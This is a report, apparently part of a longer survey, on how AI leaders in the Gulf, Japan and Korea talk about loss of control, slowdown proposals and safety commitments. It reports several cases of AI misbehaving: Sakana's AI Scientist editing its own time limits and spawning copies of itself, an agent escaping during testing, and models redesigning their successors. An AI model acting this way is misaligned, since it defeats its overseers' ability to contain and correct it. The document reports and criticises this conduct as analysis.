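The need for capital helps explain why Mensch opposes a slowdown, but not why he avoids frightening language, since Anthropic used plenty of it and raised far more money. Investors in a leading company may accept a slower race because the company keeps its lead. A company far behind has to persuade investors that it can move up, which is hard to do while promising to go slowly.

Mensch has turned this urgency into a political argument. On 12 May 2026 he told an inquiry in the French National Assembly that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe kept a meaningful share of AI's economic value, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. On 13 November, he and Hinton spoke to EU leaders at a summit about balancing AI development against its risks. The Chinese outlet 观察者网 reported that Mensch asked for speed, money and coordination, and again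 gave a two-year window, saying decisions made in that time would shape the industry for a decade.

Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year. If that brings its models close to the American ones, Mensch will have to show that Mistral can contain agents that its larger competitors could not.

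## What do AI company leaders in the Gulf say when the state owns the company?

On 7 December 2026 Peng Xiao, who runs the Abu Dhabi company G42, told a technology summit in Dubai that humanity was developing a form of intelligence that was getting harder to control. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, told the same summit that the government wanted to push businesses to go faster. *GITEX Global 2026* (Haidar, 2026) reported both speeches in English. Peng sounded much more worried than Al Olama, even though G42 is close to the state.

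### Who owns them and who chairs them

| Organisation | Owner | Who chairs or oversees it | That person's government post |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | The state fund Mubadala, a royal holding company, and foreign investors including Microsoft | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | National security adviser of the UAE, and the president's brother |
| Technology Innovation Institute, TII (Abu Dhabi) | The Abu Dhabi government, through its Advanced Technology Research Council | Faisal Al Bannai, the council's secretary general | Adviser to the UAE's president |
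| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | The Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Prime minister |

TII, which develops the Falcon models and publishes their weights, is a government research institute rather than a company, so a speech by Al Bannai is close to a government statement. Humain's chairman is also the head of the Saudi government, so its chief executive, Tareq Amin, can hardly depart from Saudi policy in public.

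Peng has slightly more distance from the state. MEED's *AI will disrupt every sector says G42 head* named Tahnoon as G42's chair, but G42 also has American shareholders, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on its board. But Peng also helps make government policy as a member of the council that develops Abu Dhabi's AI strategy, according to *Peng Xiao*, a profile on the website of Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, a hospital he chairs.

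### Mostly about capacity and access

Until late 2026, Peng's public remarks were mostly about building and spreading AI. At Davos in January 2025, he described an "intelligence grid" that would run alongside the electricity grid. "We cannot afford for intelligence not to be equally distributed," he said in English, in GZERO Media's *We're on path to building an intelligence grid, says Peng Xiao*. He also called for global governance, but the danger he stressed was that some people would go without AI.

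Peng Xiao often returned to the theme of access to AI. In a G42 press release in July 2025, he said the benefits of AI had to be as inclusive as possible. That October, he spoke by video with Sam Altman of OpenAI at GITEX, Dubai's annual technology fair. Both men said the real divide would be over access to AI, as Dayanand reported in *Sam Altman and Peng Xiao say the real AI divide is about access*.

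The comparison with electricity makes AI sound safer than it may be. When a power grid fails, engineers can restore it, and a grid doesn't pursue goals or resist being switched off. Peng himself undermined the comparison at a G42 company summit, where he urged his audience to see AI as an alternative form of intelligence and not merely as a tool, according to Abu Dhabi SME Hub's *Sam Altman, Brad Smith and 2,400+ attendees join G42’s ‘Supercharged’ AI summit*. He meant this hopefully, saying that such an intelligence could elevate civilisation.

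In 2026 he talked more about national strength. On 21 January he appeared at Davos with David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, to discuss how the United States and the UAE could compete in what *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* (PR Newswire, 2026) called the global AI race. The next day, Abu Dhabi's *Aletihad* reported that he had told Bloomberg Television the UAE had made AI a core national priority before the rest of the world caught on (Reddy, 2026, *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*). On 26 October, he said at the Dubai AI Festival that the country could reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

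The investors behind G42 talk in much the same way. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala, said in November 2026 that the AI boom was due for a mild reset, so the risk he had in mind was evidently financial. *Mubadala CEO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Al Mubarak saw computing power, not energy or money, as the biggest bottleneck.

Amin's best-known remarks are also about capacity. When Humain launched in May 2025, he told the *Financial Times* in English that the world was hungry for capacity, and that "we are definitely not taking it slow." He expected whoever finished first to secure a good part of the market. That October he said Humain aimed to make Saudi Arabia the third-largest provider of AI, after the United States and China. Neither remark shows what he thinks about catastrophic risk, because he was selling data centres to customers and investors. He presented speed simply as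 an advantage, sixteen months before his American suppliers and customers began to argue about it.

The clearest sceptic about AGI in Abu Dhabi is an academic, Eric Xing, the president of the state's AI university, MBZUAI. At Davos, he doubted that current systems are close to general intelligence. In MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos*, he argues that AI is fragile, since removing one machine from a cluster can crash everything running on it. This is a good reason to doubt some grand claims about today's systems, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because an agent that had copied itself to other machines would survive the crash and fragile software can also fail in dangerous ways.

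### "Safety" for a buyer of American chips

In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies were worried about G42's links to China. Peng replied that G42 had safeguards to protect its data from snooping. The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations* (2023) ran his reply under the heading "AI Safety", although the story was about espionage and geopolitics. An editor can confuse safety with security even in English, which has separate words for them, unlike Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both.

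Since October 2023 the United States has required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, mainly because US officials feared the chips or their computing power would reach China. G42 therefore had to convince US officials that it was a safe place for the chips. In December 2023 Peng told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware and said, "We cannot work with both sides."

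Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Smith joined the board. The companies said they had given the American and UAE governments binding assurances about the "secure, trusted, and responsible" development of AI, but they did not publish the agreement with the announcement. The *New York Times* reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026) likewise said that, under the deal, G42 separated from Chinese suppliers to fit American export controls. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. Reuters also described a possible "vault within a vault", a locked-off part of a data centre that would hold the chips and the model weights.

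These assurances are mostly about keeping technology from China. They could still reduce catastrophic risk in some cases, as three invented examples show:

- A spy tries to copy the weights of an American model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The vault helps, and it would help just as much if the thief were a terrorist who wanted the model's knowledge of biology.
- A customer rents computing power under a false name to plan a cyberattack. Checks on customers' identities, which export controls encourage, may catch this.
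- An agent running inside the vault starts to attack outside systems. Removing Huawei equipment does nothing about this, and neither does a guard at the door.

The word "responsible" might cover the third example, but no public account of the deal describes a test for loss of control or a level of capability at which Microsoft or G42 would stop. G42 has addressed such dangers elsewhere, in its own safety framework and by signing the Seoul commitments, which TII also signed.

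Gulf AI companies still depend on Washington for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of G42 and Humain, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. If each chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, 35,000 of them need around 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the power planned for the 5-gigawatt campus that the UAE and the United States had announced that May. Filling the campus would therefore take many more approvals, which gives Gulf executives a strong and continuing reason to talk about security in the sense that matters to American officials. Loss of control has mattered much less for getting chips, though that could change if Washington made American-style safety testing a condition of the licences.

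### "Bla, bla"

Al Bannai gave the bluntest Gulf answer to the September 2026 call to slow down. On 6 October, at the opening of an AI summit in Abu Dhabi, he dismissed talk of slowing AI as "bla, bla" and said everyone was going full steam ahead. Peljto (2026) reported this in Serbian in *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju*, for the Belgrade newspaper *Danas*. The English here is a literal translation, and Al Bannai probably did not speak in Serbian, so only the general sense of his remarks is reliable.

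He was wrong that everyone was going full steam ahead, because OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds about a week earlier. But companies were still training larger models and building data centres, as he said, and nothing in the American proposal would have stopped them.

Al Bannai's remark is about whether a slowdown will happen, and someone terrified of superintelligence could make the same prediction. If he meant that the UAE should speed up because others won't slow down, the argument has some force for a developer as far behind as TII, but less for the UAE as a host of data centres. Amodei's plan needs ways to check what companies are training, and the owner of a campus that American companies rent knows how much computing power each tenant uses. The Gulf states could make such checks easier or harder, even if their own models never reach the frontier.

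The local press was less dismissive than Al Bannai. On 18 September, *The National*, an Abu Dhabi newspaper owned by a member of the ruling family, published an editorial headlined *It's time to end the hyperbole about AI* (2026), but the editorial also called on governments to "regulate risks and ensure humans remain in charge". Three days later *Al Bayan*, an Arabic-language daily in Dubai, described AI as a race between fast development and safety controls, and placed a count of 435 incidents and risks in one month under its headline. So journalists in the UAE could write about the subject, and an executive who wanted to raise it had an easy opportunity to do so.

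### Peng Xiao's warning

In December, Peng told the GITEX audience what he called an urban legend, in which a young scientist shows Albert Einstein a material that melts anything it touches, and Einstein asks what could contain it. Peng said people face the same problem with AI and need to align it with humanity's core values and find better ways to "manage and contain this very powerful form of intellect". Fourteen months earlier, GITEX (2025) had promoted his conversation with Altman under a heading about "Multiplied Einstein-Level Brainpower".

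Sabah's *G42 CEO'su Xiao'dan yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) carries a fuller account by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. In it, Peng said AI models were designing their successors without human intervention, which made human oversight more vital than ever. He added that companies could not risk developing products capable of destabilising the whole banking system. He also argued that the digital world needs rebuilding, because cybersecurity is based on mathematics and AI can now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for centuries. This doesn't necessarily follow, since encryption depends on a few particular problems being slow to compute, but an AI that is strong at mathematics might well find quicker ways to solve those too.

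This is a serving chief executive's clear warning about loss of control, but it has two weaknesses. First, Peng's claim about models designing their successors goes further than some developers report. Tang Jie of Zhipu, for example, said in September that people still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change in his company's self-improvement work. Second, the harm Peng named, a banking crisis, is far from the worst that could happen if AI really is redesigning itself beyond human control. *Gitex 2026* (Cabral, 2026) reported G42's forecast of more cybersecurity incidents in 2027, which is likely to come true whether or not AI escapes control.

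Einstein's question in the legend also implies that a careful chemist would find a container before making the material. Peng asked for less than that, since he praised OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating themselves, and the published accounts of his speech contain no call for them to slow down. In July, when G42 joined an alliance started by Nvidia, he had said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*), but nobody can contain a frontier model after its weights are published. *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to build ‘agent factory’ to manage self-running AI systems* (Essaid, 2026) had reported in February that G42 was developing national infrastructure for autonomous AI. That infrastructure is a practical answer to Einstein's question if it includes good controls, but without them it gives badly behaved agents more to damage.

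Peng's warning put little of G42's business at risk. He told the same audience that even if all training of new models stopped that day, the world would not have enough computing power to run the existing ones. If he is right, G42's data centres would stay full in a slowdown. He was also praising a customer, since OpenAI is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus. A slowdown would hurt Arthur Mensch's Mistral much more than a data-centre landlord like G42. Peng may be sincere, but his speech is weaker evidence of conviction than the same words from Mensch would be.

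### Ministers and executives

At GITEX, Peng named a more serious danger than Al Olama did. Al Olama said a government can hold a company back with a hand on its chest or push it forward, and that the UAE's was "a hand on your back, pushing you to accelerate". In October he had told the Dubai AI Festival to expect disruption in both the public and private sectors, Abigael reported. Disruption is a real harm, but a much less serious one than losing control of AI.

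In November 2023, before Peng warned about control, the UAE and Saudi Arabia both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain hosted the meeting and the wording was a compromise among many governments, so a signature is weak evidence of what Gulf ministers fear. It does mean that Peng's warning did not contradict official policy.

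Their different jobs may explain much of the contrast. Al Olama's task as a minister is to attract companies to the UAE, which would be harder if he talked about uncontrollable machines. Peng deals with American developers who had spent three months discussing this danger, so he may have heard more about it and had more to gain by showing that he took it seriously. But Al Bannai, who runs a developer of AI models as well as advising the president, sounded more like Al Olama, so it is hard to say that building AI in the Gulf makes people more worried about it.

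The comparison hardly applies to Saudi Arabia, because the prime minister chairs Humain. If Amin said that Humain's or its customers' models might escape human control, he would be describing a danger in a project his own chairman launched.

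## What have technology leaders in Japan and Korea said about AI's dangers?

In the summer of 2025, Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, appointed the AI chiefs of Naver and LG to government posts. In the autumn of 2026, both men rejected the idea that Korea should slow down. Japan's most prominent voice on AI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, holds no public office. He has forecast superintelligence for years and has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI.

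### Son's forecasts of superintelligence

| Occasion | What Son forecast | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank World, Tokyo, 4 October 2023 | AGI in less than ten years | By 2033 |
| Shareholders' meeting, Tokyo, 21 June 2024 | AGI, one to ten times smarter than people, in three to five years | 2027 to 2029 |
| The same meeting | ASI, 10,000 times smarter than people, in about ten years | About 2034 |
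| Investment conference, Riyadh, 29 October 2024 | ASI, after about $9 trillion of spending on chips and data centres | 2035 |
| Blackstone podcast, October 2026 | AI 1,000 times smarter than people within ten years | By 2036 |

Son brought his date for AGI forward by at least four years in less than nine months, but his date for ASI has hardly moved. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so nobody could check the "10,000 times smarter" part of his forecast, even in 2035.

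At the first of these events, Son compared people who resist AI to goldfish, Fortune (2023) reported. At the 2024 shareholders' meeting he said, in Fortune's (2024) English version, "I think I was born to realize ASI." Nordot reported his AGI forecast from that meeting, and The Asia Business Daily's *Son Jeong-ui* reported his ASI forecast and his wish to use ASI to "evolve humanity". According to Quartz, he thought ASI could help with disease, wars and even a meteor strike. So he mentioned catastrophes at the meeting, but as things ASI would prevent.

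In June 2026 Son told CNBC that AI itself would build OpenAI's next model, because human engineers would no longer be smart enough (Farhath, 2026, *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner*). Three months later Amodei gave AI building AI as a main reason to slow down. Son was more worried that investors would lose confidence. On 24 June he told shareholders that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI", in AsiaOne's English wording (*Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son*, 2026). He also said he would run SoftBank into his seventies to bring about artificial superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son*.

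### Does Son think people will stay in control?

In a Japanese-language speech on 3 October 2024, Son distinguished *chō-chinō* (superintelligence) from *chō-chisei* (roughly "super-wisdom"). He said intelligence alone could be dangerous, and that a good system would also have compassion and treat people's happiness as its reward. In Son (2026), *CEO Message*, he also told investors that ASI needs more than high intelligence.

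Son's view is about alignment. He described the goal well but did not explain how engineers would make a machine compassionate or test whether they had succeeded. Testing would be difficult because a model that had only learned to seem kind would pass most of the tests that a kind one would.

Son went further in Seoul on 5 December 2025, when he met President Lee. Korean newspapers reported that he reused his goldfish comparison but applied it to everyone, saying ASI would be as far above people as people are above goldfish. He said people should give up the idea of controlling or teaching AI and think about living in harmony with it. Lee said this worried him a little. Son replied that people don't kill the dogs they keep at home, and that ASI would have no reason to eat anyone, since it doesn't need protein.

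Son was forecasting what is usually defined as loss of control, and recommending that people accept it. Few executives have said this so openly. His reassurance is weak because people have wiped out many species they never wanted to eat, mostly by taking the land those animals lived on. A family dog is safe because its owner likes it, so people's safety would depend on the compassion that Son had asked for a year earlier.

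Ten months later, Son sounded more worried. Speaking in Kyoto on 4 October 2026 beside Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, he said superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust to control it. "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," he added. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be 'super dangerous'*, took the quotations from Bloomberg, which called the remark uncharacteristic and linked it to recent security breaches by AI models.

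"In the wrong hands" points to misuse by people, while the other sentence suggests a threat to everyone, which is closer to loss of control. Son may have meant both. In the same speech, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he predicted that AI would start to act in the physical world through robots from 2027, and that learning machines would produce at least 20 percent of world GDP, or $46 trillion, by 2040. Those figures imply a world economy of $230 trillion, so his warning was part of a very optimistic forecast.

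Son's answer to the September call for a slowdown appeared within about ten days, on a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone. The host pointed out that OpenAI itself had admitted the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed. Son said he was not in favour of slowing down, because technical progress solves such problems. Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈* gives a long account in Chinese, and nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) has a short English summary that agrees on this point.

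Son compared AI with cars. Just as societies made rules for drivers, such as stopping at red lights and not driving drunk, he thought they should make rules for AI agents, teach the agents not to misbehave, and use technology to fend off cyberattacks. The comparison works for ordinary harms, but countries wrote their traffic laws over decades, learning from accidents that each killed a few people. Rules for a system 1,000 times smarter than its makers would have to work the first time. Drivers also obey the law partly because the police can catch them, but Son had told President Lee to stop thinking of AI as something people control.

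Setbacks at OpenAI also hurt SoftBank. Constantin reported that by October 2026 SoftBank owned roughly 13 percent of the company and had raised its last $10 billion for OpenAI in the largest sale of high-yield corporate bonds on record. SoftBank has to pay interest on those bonds however fast AI develops, so a long slowdown could hurt Son badly. In his Kyoto warning, Son asked governments to cooperate but asked nothing of OpenAI, so the warning did little to threaten his interests. It does show that he is willing to say in public that the technology is dangerous, even though he calls talk of a bubble blasphemy.

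### A telephone company and a newspaper warn of collapse

The bleakest warning from Japanese business is in a joint proposal published on 8 April 2024 by the telecoms company NTT and the Yomiuri Shimbun Group, which owns Japan's largest newspaper. In the English version, they wrote that if nobody restrained generative AI, "in the worst-case scenario, democracy and social order could collapse, resulting in wars".

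NTT and Yomiuri argued that generative AI states falsehoods confidently and makes them cheap to produce, while online platforms earn money from attention whether or not what people read is true. As a result, they said, people stop trusting what they see, and then each other, and a democracy cannot settle its disputes without some shared trust. They wanted immediate laws to protect elections and national security, along with stronger copyright protection.

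A collapse of social order followed by war would be a catastrophe. In the two companies' account, the AI systems do what people ask, and none escapes control or helps anyone build a weapon. The same is true of the warning about jobs that Chen Deli of DeepSeek gave the following year. The collapse and the war are the least certain steps in the account. Propaganda has helped to start wars before, but the companies did not estimate how much AI would add to the danger.

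Both companies had business reasons to care. A newspaper competes with free text and wants payment when developers train on its articles. NTT's interest is less obvious, because it had begun selling its own language model, tsuzumi, two weeks earlier, and companies do not usually warn that a technology they have just started selling could lead to war. The proposal probably deserves more weight for that reason, although NTT could also hope that strict rules would favour a small, carefully controlled Japanese model over the large American ones.

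### Sakana AI, Preferred Networks and Japan's light law

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that former Google researchers David Ha and Llion Jones co-founded in 2023, has published some of the most concrete evidence in Japan about AI's dangers. In August 2024 Ha and colleagues presented The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes edited its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run it wrote code that kept launching new copies of itself.

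The researchers recommended running such systems in isolation. They also warned that a version with access to an automated biology laboratory might create dangerous viruses or poisons before anyone could intervene, even if its operator did not want it to. Sakana's chief executive co-wrote this warning about catastrophic risk, which was published in English. It is more credible than a conference speech because it appeared in a technical paper about a product the company was proud of, but far fewer people heard it. Sakana continued to build self-improving systems after the paper was published.

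Preferred Networks trains the PLaMo language models and designs its own chips. Its founders, Toru Nishikawa and Daisuke Okanohara, are much better known for arguing that Japan should be able to build such systems than for any view on extreme risks.

Japanese executives have had little AI regulation to oppose. Parliament passed a law to promote AI in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The government can investigate serious abuses and give companies guidance, and companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law contains no fines and no special duties for the most capable models. NTT and Yomiuri had asked for much stricter rules. Japanese executives have had no dispute comparable to the one over European regulation, in which Arthur Mensch of Mistral could present his doubts about catastrophe as part of his case.

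The state has also funded AI developers. Sakana and a Preferred Networks subsidiary were in the first round of GENIAC, a programme started in 2024 through which the economy ministry helps pay for developers' computing power. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported a plan to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a large domestic model, with SoftBank and Preferred Networks expected to take part. Companies that hope for a share of that money have no obvious reason to suggest that Japan should wait.

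### Korea's law and its contest for a national model

Korea has a stricter law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions. Developers of very large models must also assess and reduce risks and prepare for accidents. The government set the threshold for these models at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level at which EU regulators presume a systemic risk. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

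According to iNews24, Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, told a government seminar in October 2026 that neither a list of high-impact uses nor a computing threshold can properly cover frontier models. He said these models are useful for almost anything and hard to predict.

The South Korean government wants Korean models to be competitive. In August 2025 it chose five teams, from Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and the games company NCSoft, to build a national model largely from scratch. Each team gets state support, but the government drops the weaker ones along the way. The heads of these companies were therefore competing for state support when reporters asked them about AI.

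### Does safety need many national models?

Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, made the company's best-known argument about safety, in Korean, at the leaders' session of the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. He said that a search engine lets people choose from many results, while an AI system gives them one answer, and that this difference matters most for children. If a few systems dominated, he argued, people everywhere would learn their own history and culture from them, and the systems would end up shaping the future too. He concluded that safe AI requires many models, each respecting the culture and values of its region. Naver made the same argument at the Paris summit in February 2025.

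Lee was talking about dependence. In his example, Koreans would come to see themselves through an American or Chinese model, but nobody dies and no system resists its operators. This harm could be serious and hard to undo, and it resembles Mensch's fear about AI's influence on how people think and vote. But a country could have an excellent model of its own, trained thoroughly on its own history, and still lose control of it.

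It is also a sales argument. Naver helps other governments to build models in their own languages, and Saudi Arabia is a customer.

Lee's idea could still support a better argument about catastrophe. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance per year of a serious hidden fault, a number invented for illustration. If the whole world uses one model, the chance that a fault hits everyone at once is 1 percent a year. If ten countries each use their own model, and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. Diversity protects farmers from crop disease in much the same way.

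But the chance that at least one of the ten fails rises to about 9.6 percent. Which figure matters depends on the danger. If a faulty model harms only the people who rely on it, having many models is safer than having one, because some countries will still be able to help the others. If a single escaped agent could do worldwide damage, each additional model adds another chance of that happening. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for faults that stay contained, and the effects of losing control of a model might spread.

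The faults also have to be independent, but national models often share parts. In January 2026 the Korean government dropped Naver from its contest, largely because Naver's entry used an image-processing component that Alibaba had trained and released for anyone to use. Naver defended the choice as sensible engineering. It may well have been, but a flaw in that component would have affected both companies' models.

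### Samsung and SK

Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's chair, joined the same session in May 2024 and called in general terms for international cooperation on safe and inclusive AI. Naver and Samsung also signed the Seoul commitments. Chey Tae-won, the chair of SK Group, spoke at length about AI at his company's conference in Seoul in November 2024. He said AI was held back by too few profitable uses and by shortages of chips, energy and good data, but he did not list its dangers among these bottlenecks.

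Samsung and SK make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities, so they have more at stake in American data centres than in their own models. On 14 September 2026, iNews24 asked two Korea University professors how a slowdown would affect this business. Lee Seong-yeop thought that weaker competition could reduce demand for data centres and therefore for memory. Choi Byung-ho thought demand might even grow, because developers also need a great deal of computing power to study alignment. Amodei's plan supports Choi's view, at least in the short run, because it would let training continue while models improved more slowly.

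### From Naver and LG into government

Ha Jung-woo ran AI research at Naver and Bae Kyung-hoon ran LG AI Research. In June 2025 President Lee made Ha his senior secretary for AI and nominated Bae as science minister. Bae has since also become a deputy prime minister, and by October 2026 Ha was standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs.

| | Before, as an AI executive | After, in government |
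|---|---|---|
| Ha Jung-woo | Campaigned for "sovereign AI" and headed the Naver centre responsible for AI safety, whose framework names loss of control | 1 October 2026: safe frontier AI is "not a choice but a necessity" if Korea is to join the top three |
| Bae Kyung-hoon | February 2025: LG had trained a strong model for about 7 billion won, less than DeepSeek's published figure | 16 September 2026: "We cannot now afford to slow the speed of AI" |

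(The quotations on the right are literal translations from the Korean in iNews24.)

Neither Ha nor Bae seems to have changed his mind much. Ha wanted Korean models with safety testing when he worked for Naver, and he still does. Bae used to argue that Korea could catch up cheaply and now argues that it must catch up. Their careers show that an AI executive's priorities can become national policy with little change. The president presumably chose them because they already held these views, so we can't tell from their cases how working in government affects a person's views.

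In office, Bae also argued that Korea should not slow its AI development. Four days after Amodei's essay, he posted a reply on social media whose title translates as "What AI needs is not speed control but speed responsibility". iNews24 reprinted most of it. He listed the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI among the problems that deserved serious thought. But he wrote that it is one thing for a country in the lead to adjust its speed, and "an entirely different matter" for a country that is still catching up to lower its own. He wrote that Korea should press the accelerator on research and industrial use, and have brakes that work for the dangers.

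Eric Xu of Huawei gave a similar answer the next day. Bae's answer is easier to defend, because he did not say that Koreans need to feel the risks before they can take them seriously. Korea is also further behind than China, so a Korean slowdown would do less to make the world safer. The weakness in Bae's answer is that he did not name a capability at which Korea would use the brakes. The law that might supply such a threshold begins at 10²⁶ operations and carries a fine that a large company would hardly notice.

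### Upstage and the smaller companies

The committee that Ha helps to run held a seminar on 1 October about the American call. According to *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (박, 2026), the committee answered that Korea would not slow down and would speed up its work on verification and control.

Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, went furthest, telling the seminar that AI was moving past superintelligence into an age of AI that "evolves by itself" (a literal translation). He said that slowing down in Korea would make the gap with the American companies permanent and deepen the country's dependence on them. He argued that Korea should therefore acquire self-evolving AI first, and only then consider safeguards and a change of pace, in line with what the rest of the world was doing.

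Kim is right that Korea would gain little by stopping alone, but his proposal to build self-improving AI first and consider safeguards afterwards is much harder to accept. Self-improving AI is what led Amodei to call for a slowdown, and a country that follows Kim's order is relying on the system not to cause harm before safeguards are in place. The order makes sense if Kim thinks the danger is exaggerated, but he told the seminar that the technology was coming and gave no reason to think it would be safe.

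Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company 42Maru, told ZDNet Korea on 15 September that he sympathised with the case for slowing down, because technology was advancing faster than laws and ethics. But he didn't believe that anyone could get China, Russia and North Korea to move at the same speed. He also suspected that American safety standards would hold back start-ups, Chinese companies and the Gulf states, which Koreans call "kicking away the ladder". He wanted rules that varied with a company's size and a model's risk.

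Varying the rules by risk makes more sense than varying them by company size, because a small company can still have a dangerous model.

Lee Jung-soo, chief executive of the language-data company Flitto, told iNews24 that testing had fallen far behind development because AI companies had put it off while they chased performance. He said they should use any slowdown to catch up. Flitto sells data that developers use to train and test models, so Lee would profit if they took his advice, but he was also criticising his own customers.

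The most common Korean proposal was to let research continue but be strict about what gets released. Yoo Chang-dong, a professor at the technical university KAIST, told ZDNet Korea that companies would continue their research in private whatever they promised, so rules should focus on what they sell. Park Ji-hwan, whose company ThinkforBL tests AI for reliability, compared AI to cars, as Son did, but drew a different lesson. He said that if a carmaker can't build a proper airbag, there has to be a limit on the engine's speed.

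Being strict about releasing models would not stop an agent from escaping during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. Choi Byung-ho replied to iNews24 that Korean models were not yet capable of breaking out and stealing or destroying anything. That is probably true, and it is a good reason for Korea to worry less about its own laboratories today, but the reason will no longer hold if Kim Sung-hoon gets the self-evolving AI he wants.

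Lee Han-ul, vice-president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, told the seminar that Korea should develop its own ability to assess and control dangerous models while it pursues international cooperation. His proposal fits both Korean ambitions and Amodei's plan, which requires outside evaluators. Evaluators need access to a frontier model but don't have to own one, so Korea could start this work now, without first closing the gap that Bae and Kim want to close.

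## Which safety commitments have these companies signed?

Mistral has signed more international safety commitments than any other company in these regions, although its CEO, Arthur Mensch, called extreme risks science fiction in February 2026. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, the EU's code of practice in 2025 and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The EU code and the Paris Call both list loss of control as a danger. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek signed a Chinese text that is similar to the Seoul commitments but omits their most demanding promise.

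| Document | Who signed from each region | Main promise | Catastrophic risk or loss of control? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024 | China: Zhipu; MiniMax and 01.AI from February 2025. Europe: Mistral. Gulf: G42, TII. Korea: Naver, Samsung. Japan: none | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, and don't develop or deploy a model that can't be kept below them | Neither by name; "severe risks" | Nobody; companies report on themselves |
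| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | China: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, iFlytek, 360 and seven others | Set up safety teams, test before release, protect data, disclose limitations | "Uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; no mention of catastrophe | A state-guided industry alliance gathers companies' own accounts |
| G7 Hiroshima process reporting, February 2025 | Japan: SoftBank's telecoms arm, NTT, Preferred Networks and four others. No firm from the other regions at launch | Answer a public questionnaire on managing risk | Asks about a code that covers weapons and self-copying models | The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify them |
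| EU code of practice, 10 July 2025 | Europe: Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Domyn and smaller firms. No firm from the other regions on the first list | Assess systemic risks and go ahead only if they are acceptable | Yes, including loss of control | The EU's AI Office, under the AI Act |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Europe: Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia and the French-American Hugging Face. Japan: Sakana AI, on the first list only | Disclose known risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down | Yes, including loss of control | No body so far |

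### The Seoul list

Sixteen companies, six of them from the regions in the table, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). The UK government highlighted the signatories from China and the UAE when it announced the deal. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, so at least some of them could have signed.

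MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That brought the number of signatories to 20, which matches the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February, three days after these four companies joined. 01.AI stopped training the largest models at about the same time, so its commitments covered work it had largely given up.

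A definition near the end of the Seoul text limits the commitments to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and this limit may matter more than any of the promises. Zhipu's and Mistral's models scored roughly half as much as the best American one on the October 2026 Artificial Analysis index. On a strict reading, the commitments don't cover any model from either company, or from Naver, Samsung, G42 or TII. A looser reading would include models somewhat behind the leaders, but the text doesn't say how far behind.

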